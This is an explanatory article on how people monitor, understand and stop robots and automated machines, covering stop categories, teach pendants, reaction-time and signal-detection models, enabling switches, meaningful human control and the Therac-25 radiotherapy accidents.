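# Human control and understanding of robots, and why ease of use is treated as a safety property

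## What it takes for a person to control a robot

A robot is a machine that carries out physical tasks by following a program, usually with sensors to guide it. The most familiar kind is the industrial robot, a jointed factory arm that welds, paints or moves parts. Other robots carry goods through warehouses, assist surgeons, mow lawns or drive taxis. Humanoids, which are shaped roughly like people, have also begun to work beside them. An operator is anyone who starts, instructs or supervises a robot, with or without training. A bystander is anyone near a robot who did not start it and has no assigned role in running it, such as a cleaner crossing a factory hall or a pedestrian in front of a driverless car.

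A robot is safe to use only if the people controlling it can tell what it is doing, predict what it will do next, and stop or redirect it in time. Engineers and regulators therefore treat some kinds of ease of use as part of safety, alongside strong brakes and reliable wiring.

### The chain behind every intervention

Engineers use "override" for any way a person can take precedence over what a robot is doing, from a brief pause to full manual control. For any override to work, someone has to notice that something is wrong, understand what the robot is doing, decide what to do, and reach a control. Then the robot has to respond.

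Suppose a robot mower is crossing a garden at half a metre per second, and its sensors have missed a cat asleep two metres ahead. Its owner has four seconds to stop it. If she is reading, she notices nothing. If she is watching but the mower usually turns just before that patch of grass, she assumes it is about to turn and waits. Even if she understands the danger, she may lose two seconds deciding whether to run at the mower or shout at the cat. The stop button is on the mower's back, five metres away. Her phone is closer, but the app opens on a map of the lawn, so she has to look for the stop button. Even if she finds it, the cat is still in danger if the wheels halt but the blade keeps spinning, or if the mower finishes its strip before stopping.

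The delays add up, so time saved at one link is available for the others, but no amount of speed elsewhere makes up for a link that fails outright. Factories have long limited the speed of robot arms during programming to leave time for these delays. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a chapter of the manual that the US workplace-safety agency writes for its inspectors, gives the limit as 250 millimetres per second. At that speed, an arm half a metre from a programmer's hand takes two seconds to reach it. Whether two seconds is enough depends on how fast people react to unexpected movement.

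### Errors that belong to the design

Usability, or ease of use, is how well particular people in a particular setting can reach their goals with a device without undue effort or mistakes. A control panel that suits a trained welder in a bright hall may therefore be hard for a nurse to use at three in the morning.

A use error is an action or omission by a user that produces a result neither the maker intended nor the user expected. Safety engineers treat it as a property of the design, not as the user's fault. OSHA describes a common example in which a worker tells the robot to move left but, from where the worker stands, it moves right, perhaps because the arm hangs from the ceiling. A designer would expect the next worker to make the same mistake, and would change the control rather than tell the worker to concentrate. The European Union's 2023 Machinery Regulation, which applies from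 January 2027, similarly requires that human errors a maker could reasonably foresee not lead to hazardous situations.

Mode confusion occurs when the user believes the machine is in one operating state while it is in another, and so misreads or misdirects it. Better training does little to prevent this error. The term comes from aviation, where the first complex digital cockpits gave pilots autopilots with many modes. Ladkin (2009), in *Securing the Interface*, applied the idea to mobile robots, treating mode confusion as a contradiction between the machine's stored picture of the world and what the person believes about it. For example, a serving robot might pour hot coffee on a guest's head because the head is where the robot has recorded the cup to be.

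Ladkin points out that removing the contradiction is not enough. A pilot who asks "What is it doing now?" no longer believes anything false, but still does not know what the aircraft is doing. Ladkin therefore adds a stricter requirement that everyone who needs a parameter's value to do their part must have its true value. When a Lufthansa airliner landed at Warsaw in 1993, too little weight rested on the wheels for the automatic system to deploy the panels that dump lift and help the brakes. Ladkin conjectures that the crew could have taken off again if an indicator had shown them this during those seconds.

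He also recounts a third-hand story about an android standing in the corner of a meeting room that suddenly began to move fast. A researcher elsewhere was loading new software into it and did not realise that the robot was executing the software as it arrived. The people in the room did not know why the robot was moving, and the researcher, the only person who could have explained it, did not know that it was moving and so had no reason to stop it.

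### Kinds of stop

An emergency stop is a manual control, usually a red button, that halts a machine and keeps it halted until someone resets the control. Resetting it must only permit a restart, not cause one, because someone may still be under the robot's arm. A protective stop is triggered by a safety device, without a human decision. One such device is a light curtain, a row of light beams across an opening that detects when someone reaches through. Microsoft's *Robot Safety Basics* requires every robot system to have both kinds of stop, with the emergency stop independent of the protective stop.

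Standards sort stops by what happens to the power, and Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* gives the European version in a few lines:

- **Category 0** cuts power to the motors at once, and the machine comes to rest however it can.
- **Category 1** keeps the power on to bring the machine to rest under control, then cuts it.
- **Category 2** brings the machine to rest and leaves the power on.

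The American rules use the same scheme. Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations* assigns emergency stops to category 1, while the robot maker ABB lets the installer choose between category 0 and category 1, according to the *Robot stopping functions* section of its safety manual. Category 2 suits a robot that shares its space with a worker. As OSHA describes it, the arm stands still while the worker is inside, any movement then triggers an immediate stop, and the arm may resume by itself once the space is empty. This saves time and wear, but a robot about to move can look exactly like one that is switched off.

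All these stops are meant to bring the machine to a safe state, the condition it should reach after a stop or fault, in which it endangers nobody. For a factory robot arm, this usually means standing still, although an arm that loses hydraulic pressure can drop on a worker. Stopping does not make every machine safe, because an aircraft cannot stop in the air and a two-legged robot may fall over when it loses power.

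### Where ease of use stands among safety measures

Engineers make machines safe by following a fixed order of preference called the three-step method. The designer first removes or reduces the hazard, for example by making the arm lighter or closing gaps that could trap a hand. Guards and protective devices, such as fences, light curtains and gates that stop the robot when opened, deal with the danger that design cannot remove. Instructions, warning signs and training come last. In its machine-safety standard, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2003) justified this order on the grounds that protection built into the machine tends to last, whereas experience shows that guards fail or people bypass them, and that people do not always follow instructions. ISO's draft revision keeps the method.

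The European Union calls the emergency stop "a backup to other safeguarding measures and not a substitute for them", and ABB's manual has a similar warning. It is only a backup because, unlike a light curtain, which works automatically, it depends on a person to notice the danger, understand it and decide to act. That person may be frightened, or may be the one whose hand is in the machine.

One objection is that ease of use should not count as safety, because the best protection works without anyone having to act, and the emergency stop button, which someone has to press, is only a backup. The money for a clearer screen could instead pay for a better fence. European law also requires designers to limit the need for operators to intervene.

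But the same clause also requires that any unavoidable intervention be easy and safe. Much intervention is unavoidable, because somebody has to program the robot, free jammed parts and replace worn cables. OSHA cites studies from Sweden and Japan in which many robot accidents happened during installation, testing, programming and maintenance rather than normal running. The manual gives no rate, but the danger is easy to explain, since people doing this work stand within the arm's reach, sometimes with the power on and some of the safeguards disabled. In one accident on OSHA's list, a service worker cleaned the reflector of a light sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. The sensor then sent its signal, and the robot resumed its path and struck the worker. OSHA blames insufficient safeguarding and the failure to isolate the power, and both explanations are surely right. The worker also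 seems not to have known that cleaning the reflector would restart the robot.

Outside factories, there is often no fence between robots and people, and a household robot cannot be fenced off from the household. The people who live with it have had no training, and its appearance may mislead them. Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanoid Factors* that human-like looks and movements make people credit a humanoid with understanding it does not have, which leads to confusion and misuse.

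The layout of the ISO standard weakens the objection further. Clause 6.2 of ISO (2010) is titled "Inherently safe design measures", which is the top-ranked category. In the Malaysian edition, Standards Malaysia's *MS ISO 12100* (2012), clause 6.2.8 is "Observing ergonomic principles". Fitting the machine to its users therefore ranks above the fence, which in turn ranks above the red button. However, ergonomics also covers posture and lifting, and its place in that clause does not make every convenient feature a safety feature.

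### The tasks that automation leaves to people

Automation may leave people with the work they are worst placed to do. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, made this argument about process plants and aircraft cockpits in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), and most of it carries over to robots. She described designers who regard the operator as unreliable and so automate whatever they can, leaving the operator with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. In practice, that means watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

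Bainbridge cites experiments from around 1950 which found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. A deeper difficulty is that if a computer does the job because it decides faster and considers more factors than a person can, the person cannot check its decisions as it makes them.

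Taking over is harder still, partly because manual skill fades without use. An experienced operator adjusts a process with a few well-timed actions, and the output moves smoothly to its new level, while a beginner overshoots and swings back and forth around the target. After enough months of watching, the experienced operator may perform like the beginner. Someone taking over also lacks current knowledge of the process. Bainbridge notes that manual operators would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone called to the controls by an alarm has had no time to do this, and the alarm probably means that something unusual is wrong, which calls for more skill than an ordinary day. Bainbridge therefore calls it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest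 investment in training.

Her remedies depend on how much time there is to respond. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the machine should do it automatically. If a failure develops within seconds, the response must be automatic and reliable. If such a response can't be built and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the plant should not be built. For slower failures, people need practice, either at the real controls for part of each shift or on a simulator. She also wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", because a controller that compensates for a growing fault keeps operators from noticing it until it is beyond control.

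Bainbridge's five-page paper is an argument supported by other people's studies, some of which show benefits from automation. In a cockpit simulator with a heavy workload, for example, overall control was better with the autopilot on. Bainbridge claims only that automating a task does not necessarily remove its difficulties, and that some of them come back to the operator in a worse form.

She speculated, without testing the idea, that a display that is very easy to take in will support quick reactions but may teach the operator little about how the process works, because people remember information better when they have had to think about what it means. The operator will need to understand how the process works when something unfamiliar happens.

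*The ironies of human factors* (2025) adapts her title to criticise the profession that quotes it. The paper argues that human factors engineers treat variation in how people work as a liability to remove or control, although their own training programmes, procedures and automation would not work without that variation. The same criticism could be made of the three-step method, which relies least on what people do, even though people cope with whatever the designer did not foresee.

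### Meaningful human control

Bainbridge's operator works in a control room, but autonomous weapons select and attack targets after launch without further human intervention. The debate about these weapons raised the question of how people can control a machine when nobody is at the controls. Campaigners and governments called for "meaningful human control" without explaining in detail what the phrase meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) gave a detailed account in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, which they intended to apply to driverless cars and other civilian machines as well.

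They argue that a person can be present without being in control. Someone who pushes a button by reflex whenever a light comes on affects the outcome but has neither the information nor the options to steer it. The account they propose adapts a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which people are responsible for an action when the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone under a powerful drug fails the first condition because they do not respond to reasons. Someone who has been brainwashed may meet that condition but fails the second, because the reasons they respond to are somebody else's.

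They derive two necessary conditions from this. One, tracking, requires that the system respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, and to the facts those reasons depend on, so that its behaviour would change if they changed. Good results alone do not establish this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use the example of an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without a mistake by detecting snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A robot that had learned to stop for the orange vests of its test crew, and not for people, would have the same defect, and nobody would find out until it encountered someone without an orange vest.

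Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand both what the system can do and what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold that same person to account for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but feel no responsibility for its use, and commanders who accept the responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody is in control in this case, even though everyone means well. The maker and the owner of a household robot could easily be divided in the same way. Tracing is meant to ensure that somebody is able and motivated to prevent harm, and only partly to find someone to blame afterwards.

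This idea of control is wider than the chain of intervention because it does not require a person near the switch. Designers can even improve tracking by changing the surroundings, for instance by giving automated cars their own lane if they cannot cope with cyclists. But a robot might meet both conditions through a conscientious engineer in a distant office while the bystander in front of it has no way to stop it. The theory also leaves open whose reasons count and how reliably a machine must respond to them, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system under meaningful human control can still serve bad ends. An emergency stop has the opposite weakness, since it can work perfectly on a machine that nobody understands.

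Machine designers already treat starting and stopping differently. Under the European rules, only a deliberate action should start a dangerous movement, the stop control takes priority over the start control, and the emergency stop works in every mode. A good start button is therefore deliberately a little awkward to use, whereas a convenient robot is one that anyone can set to work with a sentence and then forget about. Yet OSHA names over-familiarity as the most common problem among people who program and maintain robots, and the operators Bainbridge described stopped watching because the plant had run well for so long. It is therefore an open question whether making a robot easy to stop and understand serves the same end as making it easy to start, instruct and ignore, or whether people sometimes give up one to get the other.

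## The factory robot's hand-held controller

Most factory robots work behind a fence, but the person who first shows them what to do usually goes inside it. This person carries a teach pendant, a portable controller with buttons or a screen, connected to the robot by a cable. The pendant makes the robot move and is also the nearest means of stopping it.

### Teaching from within the arm's reach

To teach a robot, the worker switches it to teach mode and uses the pendant's buttons to drive the arm to the first point. The worker stores that position, adds details such as the speed or a waiting time, and drives the arm to the next point. In automatic mode, the robot plays back the stored points. On some robots, the worker pulls the arm through the job by hand while the controller records its path. Programs can also be prepared on a computer away from the robot, but somebody generally has to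 correct the positions at the machine, where some safeguards may be off.

*Human Motor Reactions to Dangerous Motions in Robot Operations* (Helander and Karwan, 1987) describes a factory where three robots welded steel frames for computer cabinets. To reprogram a weld, the operator stood 10 to 20 inches (25 to 50 centimetres) from the welding nozzle. The site had no safety gates or pressure-sensitive floor mats, and the painted line marking how far the arm could reach had faded. About thirty times a day, an operator cleaned the welding tip from a spot where the emergency stop was out of reach.

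Two of the robots were versions of the same model, but the operators found them confusing because their pendants had different layouts and their wrists moved differently. The keys on one pendant gave no tactile feedback, so it was hard to tell whether a press had registered. Both operators were well trained, and they worried more about the welding than about the moving arm. They reported no accidents and one close call, when the power faltered during programming and the arm suddenly moved downwards.

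Even when a robot is motionless, it is hard to tell whether it is safe to approach. Helander and Karwan repeat a Japanese list of five reasons why an arm may have stopped: someone pressed the emergency stop, someone paused it, a part failed, the program is waiting for a condition, or the job is done. In an experiment by the Japanese ergonomist Mitsuo Nagamachi, a robot dropped a part beneath its arm and paused, and subjects judged how dangerous it would be to pick the part up. They rated it completely safe when the pause lasted three or four seconds. Nagamachi thought they were wrong, and that the robot should have been switched off first. Helander and Karwan suspect that the subjects, who were students in a university laboratory, were more willing to call it safe than workers would have been.

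A colleague can also start the robot by accident. An older edition of the American inspectors' manual, OSHA's *Industrial Robots and Robot System Safety*, describes a case where a worker accidentally tripped the power switch while someone else was servicing an assembly robot, and the arm struck that person's hand. Engineers guard against this with a single point of control, so that no other control can start the robot while the pendant is in use.

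### The accident record

*A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements* (Helander, Karwan and Etherton, 1987) cites an early Swedish study that found fifteen accidents among 270 robots in two and a half years, or one per 45 robot-years. Industrial presses, until then the most hazardous machines in industry, had one per 50 press-years. With only fifteen robot accidents, the difference could easily be chance. More usefully, the study found that a common cause was "pushing the wrong controls", a use error that gives reason to look at the controls.

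*Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants* (Collins, 1989) cites a Japanese survey in which 33 percent of robot injuries involved programming. In half of these cases the robot moved wrongly, and in the other half a machine working with it was at fault. A third is a large share, because programming takes up little of a robot's working life. At the welding factory, operators adjusted weld positions about once a week and programmed a new job about twice a year. By the late 1980s, robots had killed two people in the United States and ten in Japan.

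More recent figures from Germany suggest a much lower accident rate. *Industrial robots* (2015), published by the country's statutory accident insurers (DGUV), reports between 138 and 377 notifiable accidents a year from 2005 to 2012, meaning accidents that kept the victim off work for more than three days. Between 3 and 15 a year were serious. Germany had 126,000 robot systems at the start of that period and about 162,000 at the end, so even the worst year had fewer than one accident per 330 robots. Because the count includes some other automatic handling machines, the true rate for robots is lower still. The Swedish researchers may have counted minor injuries that the Germans left out, so the two rates are not strictly comparable. The insurers also did not break their figures down by task, so the figures do not show whether teaching is still as dangerous relative to ordinary running.

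### Reaction time in three parts

Helander, Karwan and Etherton wanted to work out whether a person who sees the arm coming has time to stop it. If the arm is a distance d away and approaches at speed v, it arrives after d/v seconds. They divide the person's response into three parts:

T = Tp + Td + Tm

Tp is the time to perceive the movement, Td the time to decide whether to press the stop button, and Tm the time to move the hand to it. The arm hits the person if T is at least d/v. It also hits a person who perceives the movement in time but wrongly decides that it is harmless. The total risk is the probability of a late response plus the probability of a wrong decision.

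A person usually takes between 0.05 and 0.2 seconds to perceive the arm's movement. It takes longer if the arm is small, slow or hard to see against its background, or if the person is busy with something else. Helander and colleagues expected the effect of being busy to be the hardest to model. A worker whose back is turned may not perceive the movement at all.

For the hand movement they use Fitts' law, a rule from experimental psychology under which reaching a target takes longer the farther away and the smaller it is:

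Tm = Im × log₂(D/S + 0.5)

D is the distance to the button, S is its size, and Im is a constant of roughly 0.07 to 0.12 seconds. If Im is 0.1 seconds, a button 2.5 centimetres wide takes about 0.13 seconds to reach from 5 centimetres away and 0.31 seconds from 20 centimetres. Moving the button four times as far away adds less than a fifth of a second.

The decision is the most interesting part of the model. Robot arms move all the time, and nearly all of their movements are safe, so the worker has to pick out the rare dangerous one. Helander and colleagues treat this as a problem in signal detection theory, which describes how people separate a signal from similar-looking noise. A worker who presses too readily keeps stopping a healthy robot, while one who waits for certainty may be hit. The best threshold is

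β = ((1 − p′)/p′) × g

Here p′ is the share of movements that are dangerous, and g is the loss from a needless stop relative to the harm that a necessary stop prevents. The worker should press once the movement they see is β times as likely to come from a dangerous robot as from a safe one.

Suppose one movement in a thousand is dangerous, and an injury is a thousand times as bad as a needless stop. Then β is about 1, and the worker should press as soon as danger is the better explanation of what they see. If a foreman makes every needless stop ten times as unpleasant, β rises to about 10, and the worker waits for stronger evidence while the arm keeps moving. People tend to choose less extreme thresholds than the formula recommends, which would soften the effect. But Helander and colleagues warn that pressure to "keep the line moving" can set the threshold too high, and note that management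 can change g through its instructions and feedback.

The model was mainly a plan for experiments, and only a small pilot was run. Nine men aged 20 to 60 watched an arm move back and forth between two points and hit a palm-sized button if the arm went past its target, which happened three times in each trial of 20 to 30 movements. At 15 centimetres per second, the arm overran by an average of 6 centimetres before it stopped, and at 45 centimetres per second by 10.9 centimetres. Tripling the speed less than doubled the overrun because reaction time fell from about 0.4 to 0.25 seconds.

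Helander and colleagues explain that the faster overrun was easier to see. Their figures fit a simple model in which the men had to see the arm about 3.5 centimetres past the target to be sure it had overrun, then took about 0.16 seconds to respond. A faster arm covers that distance sooner. At 25 centimetres per second, the model gives a reaction time of just over 0.3 seconds, and the time measured in the pilot was 0.31.

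These times are shorter than would be likely in ordinary work, because the men were doing nothing but waiting for the arm to misbehave. In a Japanese study, *Evaluation of Danger Perception Ability by Tactile Sense of the Aged* (Fukaya, 1993), subjects rested a hand on a small robot that started suddenly at a random moment. They stopped it in about 0.39 seconds when they had nothing else to do, waited less than ten seconds and kept their other hand on the stop button. They took 0.92 seconds when they read a book for two or three minutes with that hand away from the button. The robot's speed made no clear difference in this set-up, presumably because subjects could feel the arm start and did not have to wait for it to pass a mark. People who listened for the motor from half a metre away missed 30 percent of the starts, even in a room no noisier than an office.

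### How slow is slow enough

The American standard of 1986 already contained OSHA's speed limit of 25 centimetres per second for teaching, and the draft international standard proposed the same. Helander and Karwan call the limit "clearly arbitrary" and say that members of the responsible committees admitted this. Japan's recommendation of 14 centimetres per second, by contrast, came from an experiment.

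In that experiment, Noboru Sugimoto and colleagues had eleven people press a pendant button that should have made a robot rise. The robot moved towards them instead, as though they had pressed the wrong button. They took 0.53 seconds on average to stop it. To allow for slow responses, the researchers added two standard deviations, which gave 1.42 seconds. The table shows how far an arm travels in each of these times at the speed limits then under discussion.

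| Teaching speed | Where it applied | Travel in 0.53 s | Travel in 1.42 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 cm/s | Japan, automatic setting | 7.4 cm | 19.9 cm |
| 15 cm/s (6 in/s) | Underwriters Laboratories, a US testing body | 8.1 cm | 21.6 cm |
| 25 cm/s (10 in/s) | American standard and ISO proposal | 13.3 cm | 35.5 cm |
| 50 cm/s | Japan, upper limit if the worker raises the speed | 26.5 cm | 71.0 cm |

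Someone teaching a robot may need to put their face 20 to 30 centimetres from the arm to see what it is doing. If the arm moves towards them at 14 centimetres per second, a person who reacts slowly can stop it just short of their face. At 25 centimetres per second, it reaches their face before they respond, although a person with average reactions is still safe.

Even the Japanese limit leaves almost no margin. The calculation ignores the distance the arm travels while braking, which DGUV says depends on load, speed and how far the arm is extended. Reaction times in the experiment also varied very widely relative to their average, so a few responses must have been far slower than the rest, and eleven people are too few to show how slow the slowest workers would be. Accounts of the task also differ. Helander and Karwan say the subjects released a button they were already holding, but the shorter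 paper with Etherton says they pushed a stop button, which would normally take longer.

A slow arm can also make people feel safe enough to stand too close. When Nagamachi asked subjects to stand at the nearest safe distance from an approaching arm, they chose a median of 19.5 centimetres when it moved at 46 centimetres per second, but only 1.3 centimetres when it moved at 14. That left them about 0.4 seconds to react to the fast arm and less than 0.1 seconds for the slow one, which is too short for anyone.

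One defence of the 25-centimetre-per-second limit is that it makes a collision milder even when the arm is moving too fast for someone to avoid it. According to DGUV, an arm at this speed generally poses only a bumping hazard. Where the arm could crush or shear a hand, for example when placing a part in a fixture, DGUV recommends going slower still. Milder collisions are a better reason for the limit than reaction time, but the limit protects least in the tight spaces where teaching often takes place.

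The current international standard, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), also known as ISO 10218, still sets a maximum of 250 millimetres per second for reduced speed, but it changes how robots must keep to that limit. The previous edition allowed designers to leave the speed unmonitored and rely on the worker to stop a robot that went too fast. According to KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024), an interview with the automation company's safety specialists about the draft, all but the weakest robots now need a safety system that checks the speed during teaching.

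### Where to put the stop button

In the 1980s, hand-held robot controllers, called pendants, had no standard layout, and makers put the emergency stop on the front, the sides or the top. A draft American standard called for a red, unobstructed button but didn't specify its position or minimum size. Collins, at the US government's institute for occupational safety research, tested ten positions and two diameters, half an inch and one inch. Twelve men aged 21 to 30 stood behind a plywood barrier with three fingers on a touch pad and watched a robot repeat a task. When the robot moved erratically, they released the pad and hit the emergency stop.

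The fastest combination, a large button on the front, took 0.110 seconds on average. The slowest, a small button on the left side, took 0.169 seconds. The hand could move straight to a button on the front, but had to change direction to reach one on an edge. The larger button was faster in every position, though never by more than 0.017 seconds. With the constants above, Fitts' law predicts that doubling the diameter would save about 0.05 seconds or more. Perhaps the buttons were easy to hit without careful aim because they stuck out so far from the surface.

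Collins started the timer when the fingers left the pad, so the experiment measured only the movement to the button, after the subject had noticed the danger and decided to act. The best button was 0.06 seconds faster than the worst, and a robot arm moving at 25 centimetres per second travels 1.5 centimetres in that time. The gap between Fukaya's alert subjects and those who were reading, with their hand away from the button, was about nine times as large. Still, a better button costs almost nothing, and a maker can move a button more easily than keep a worker alert. The button's position might also matter more to someone who, unlike Collins's subjects, had not just practised twenty emergency stops.

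Fukaya tried putting the button on the robot's arm, under the worker's hand, expecting that a runaway arm would push the button against the hand and stop. People did respond slightly faster, but the arm's movement did not press the button. Holding a hand still in the air was too tiring, so people rested it on the arm, and the hand moved with the arm until they pressed the button themselves. One person complained that keeping the hand in place was exhausting.

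### A switch for people who grip or let go

An enabling device is a switch on the pendant, under the worker's fingers, and the robot can move only while the switch is pressed. The worker can stop the robot by letting go, without searching for a button. The first versions had two positions, on and off, and people called them dead man's switches because they stop the machine if the person holding them collapses.

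In Control Design's *Machinery Safeguarding Design* (2002), Jeff Fryman of the Robotic Industries Association, the American trade body, remarks that a dead man's switch can get its operator killed. Many people in danger instinctively tighten their grip, especially on something meant to protect them, and with a two-position switch this keeps the robot moving. An electric shock can also clench the hand, with the same effect.

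The three-position switch stops the robot whether the worker lets go or clenches. A light spring holds the switch off until the worker squeezes it to the middle position, where the robot may move. A much stiffer spring resists further squeezing, so the worker can feel where the middle is, but a panicked grip overcomes it and stops the robot. As the hand relaxes, the switch passes back through the middle, and the robot must stay stopped so that it doesn't start moving just as the frightened worker begins to recover.

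There is little published evidence for the two reactions. Fryman refers to studies and anecdotes without naming any, and a note in the American robot standard mentions tests just as briefly. Neither gives the share of people who let go or squeeze. The design works whatever that share is, which is a large part of its appeal. It does not protect a worker who has not noticed the danger, or who freezes with the switch half pressed.

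The enabling switch must not start the robot by itself. The worker also has to hold a separate movement button, but DGUV warns that this button need not be built to the same safety standard. If it fails unnoticed, squeezing the enabling switch alone could move the arm, and DGUV wants training courses to mention this. A second person inside the fence may need a second enabling switch, since the first protects that person only if the programmer reacts quickly enough.

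The enabling switch matters most when the robot runs at full speed. Workers sometimes have to watch a finished program at its real speed from inside the fence, and the standard provides a manual high-speed mode for this. DGUV asks for at least half a metre of clearance between robot and fence. Fukaya gives the top speed of a medium-sized arm's forearm as one metre per second. At that speed, the forearm would cross the gap in half a second.

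Under the 2025 standard, every pendant for a Class II robot must have a three-position enabling device, according to *What evolving robot standards mean for implementations of cobots* (Shida, 2026). Shida works for a company that makes these devices. A robot is in Class II if its moving mass exceeds 10 kilograms, its force exceeds 50 newtons or its speed exceeds 250 millimetres per second. Robots within all three limits are in Class I, and their makers may leave the device out if a risk assessment shows that it is unnecessary. The enabling device and the emergency stop must both be physically wired, so a tablet can serve as the pendant's screen but cannot replace either control.

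The standard also grades safety functions by reliability, on a scale from a to e. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, by a member of the standards committee, lists a default grade of d for the enabling function and a lower grade of c for the emergency stop. The emergency stop can have a lower grade because someone who presses it already knows about the danger and can see if the robot has not stopped. Fryman argues that an automatic safeguard must be more reliable because the person relying on it may not know that they are in danger or that the safeguard has failed.

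The United States adopted the new text in October 2025, according to ANSI, the American standards institute. In September 2026, the European Union recognised it as a way for makers to show that they meet EU machinery law. The text applies only to workplaces that are closed to the public and where the people near the robot are working adults.

### The price of a stop

A worker may notice the danger and have a good button within reach but still not press it, because an emergency stop can halt a whole production line. Somebody then has to reset the button, restart the machines and perhaps explain the stoppage. In the signal detection model, this disruption raises g, so the worker waits for more evidence before pressing the button. Fryman describes a worse outcome, in which operators see the emergency stop as an obstacle to their work and find ways to defeat it.

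The remedy published in Control Design is to avoid using the emergency stop for everything. If a worker only needs to enter one part of a line, a separate safety stop can halt the few machines there and let them restart without the full emergency reset. The 2025 standard goes further by requiring a normal stop for routine use, such as at the end of a shift. This stop brings the robot to rest safely, for example without dropping its load, and IBF Solutions says it should also reduce misuse of the emergency stop.

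In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) proposes more generally that people should be able to change what a machine does temporarily, after which it resumes by itself. He argues that people avoid the emergency stop because restarting is slow and expensive, so they let a process run even when they would rather interrupt it. He developed the idea of intervenability with Albrecht Schmidt in 2017. In one of his examples, a driver pauses a self-parking car until a group of small children has passed. In another, a truck driver switches off an emergency braking assistant because it reacts to cars merging from a slip road, then forgets to switch it back on. With a button that suspended the assistant for a fixed time, the driver would not have to remember.

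Besides pausing the machine, a person can intervene by taking over the steering for a while or changing a threshold for one job only. Herrmann wants the controls to be as easy to reach as an emergency stop, and the effects to be easy to undo. Everyone affected, including people who did not start the intervention, should be able to tell when it begins and ends.

The proposal would lower g and should therefore make people more willing to interrupt a machine they have doubts about, but whether it does so in practice is unknown. Herrmann acknowledges that nobody has yet built a complete interface of this kind, and that it is hard to test in a laboratory because the situations it is meant for are rare and unpredictable. His claim that people avoid emergency stops is plausible and agrees with Fryman's experience, but he does not measure how often they do.

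Automatic resumption is also the wrong feature for a worker within the arm's reach, because a timer cannot detect whether the worker has finished. A timed pause better suits someone outside the fence who wants to check a doubtful weld or let a colleague pass at a safe distance. Herrmann would also have the machine record each intervention, so that if workers pause it at the same point every day, someone can correct the program.

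## Medical machines: Therac-25 and surgical robots

Making a paused machine easy to restart can also be dangerous. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine of the 1980s, let its operator resume an interrupted treatment by pressing one key. It was not a robot in the usual sense, but a computer moved its parts into position and turned on the beam while the operator sat outside a shielded room. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave massive overdoses to six patients, three of whom died from the effects. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and government records.

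### A console built for speed

The Therac-25 treated patients with either electrons or X-rays. Its electron beam was about 100 times as strong in X-ray mode, where it hit a target to produce X-rays and a filter absorbed much of the output. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path for each mode. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient would receive a huge dose. Independent circuits and mechanical interlocks prevented this on an earlier model, the Therac-20. The maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), left some of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead.

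Operators set part of the machine by hand beside the patient, then typed the prescription and the same settings at the console. The computer allowed treatment only if the two sets of values matched. Operators complained that the typing took too long, so before delivering the first machine, AECL let them copy the values from the treatment room by pressing the return key. When they did, the computer compared those values with copies of themselves.

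When the software detected a fault, it either suspended the treatment, which required a full reset, or paused it. After a pause, the operator could press P for "proceed", up to five times. Many error messages consisted of the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, which the operator's manual did not explain. Faults were common, and one therapist reported that on some days the machine stopped about 40 times because the dose rate seemed too low.

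At a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, the Therac-25 paused after five seconds and displayed a reading of no dose. The operator pressed P to proceed, as was normal practice, and pressed it again after each new pause until the machine suspended treatment. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received between 13,000 and 17,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a typical single treatment.

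### Eight seconds at Tyler

In March 1986, an experienced operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays out of habit when she needed "e" for electrons. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter, pressed return several times to keep the other values, and turned on the beam. The machine paused and displayed "Malfunction 54" and a dose of 6 units instead of the 202 she had requested, and she pressed P to resume treatment.

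The patient had felt as if hot coffee had been poured on his back and was getting up to find help when the beam came on again. The operator's video screen was unplugged and the intercom was broken, so she did not know he was hurt until he pounded on the door. He died five months after the accident. Later simulations suggested that he had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second.

Three weeks after this accident, the same operator made the same correction for another patient, and the same message appeared. This time the intercom worked, so she heard a loud noise and the patient moaning, and she ran into the room instead of pressing P. The earlier accident had probably made her warier, but the intercom also gave her information that the console did not. It came too late to save the patient, who died within three weeks.

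The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with her until they could reproduce the fault, and found that it depended on typing speed. The software took about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets. If the operator corrected the mode and returned to the bottom of the screen within that time, the software did not register part of the change. The screen showed electrons and the turntable moved to the electron position, but the beam was still set for X-rays. Reading the screen more carefully could not have prevented this mode confusion. Hager needed practice to type fast enough, and AECL's engineer could not reproduce the fault until Hager told him to hurry.

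### Which conveniences removed a check

Leveson and Turner warn designers that making an interface as easy as possible to use can conflict with safety. They write that the Therac-25's design "enhanced usability at the expense of safety" by not requiring operators to re-enter a prescription after a mistake and by letting them confirm entries with the return key.

Letting the operator press return instead of retyping each entry removed a check, but that check would not have prevented the Tyler accidents, because her final entries were correct. The shortcut contributed to the accidents by speeding up her work. Retyping everything would probably have taken more than eight seconds, which would have kept the bug hidden.

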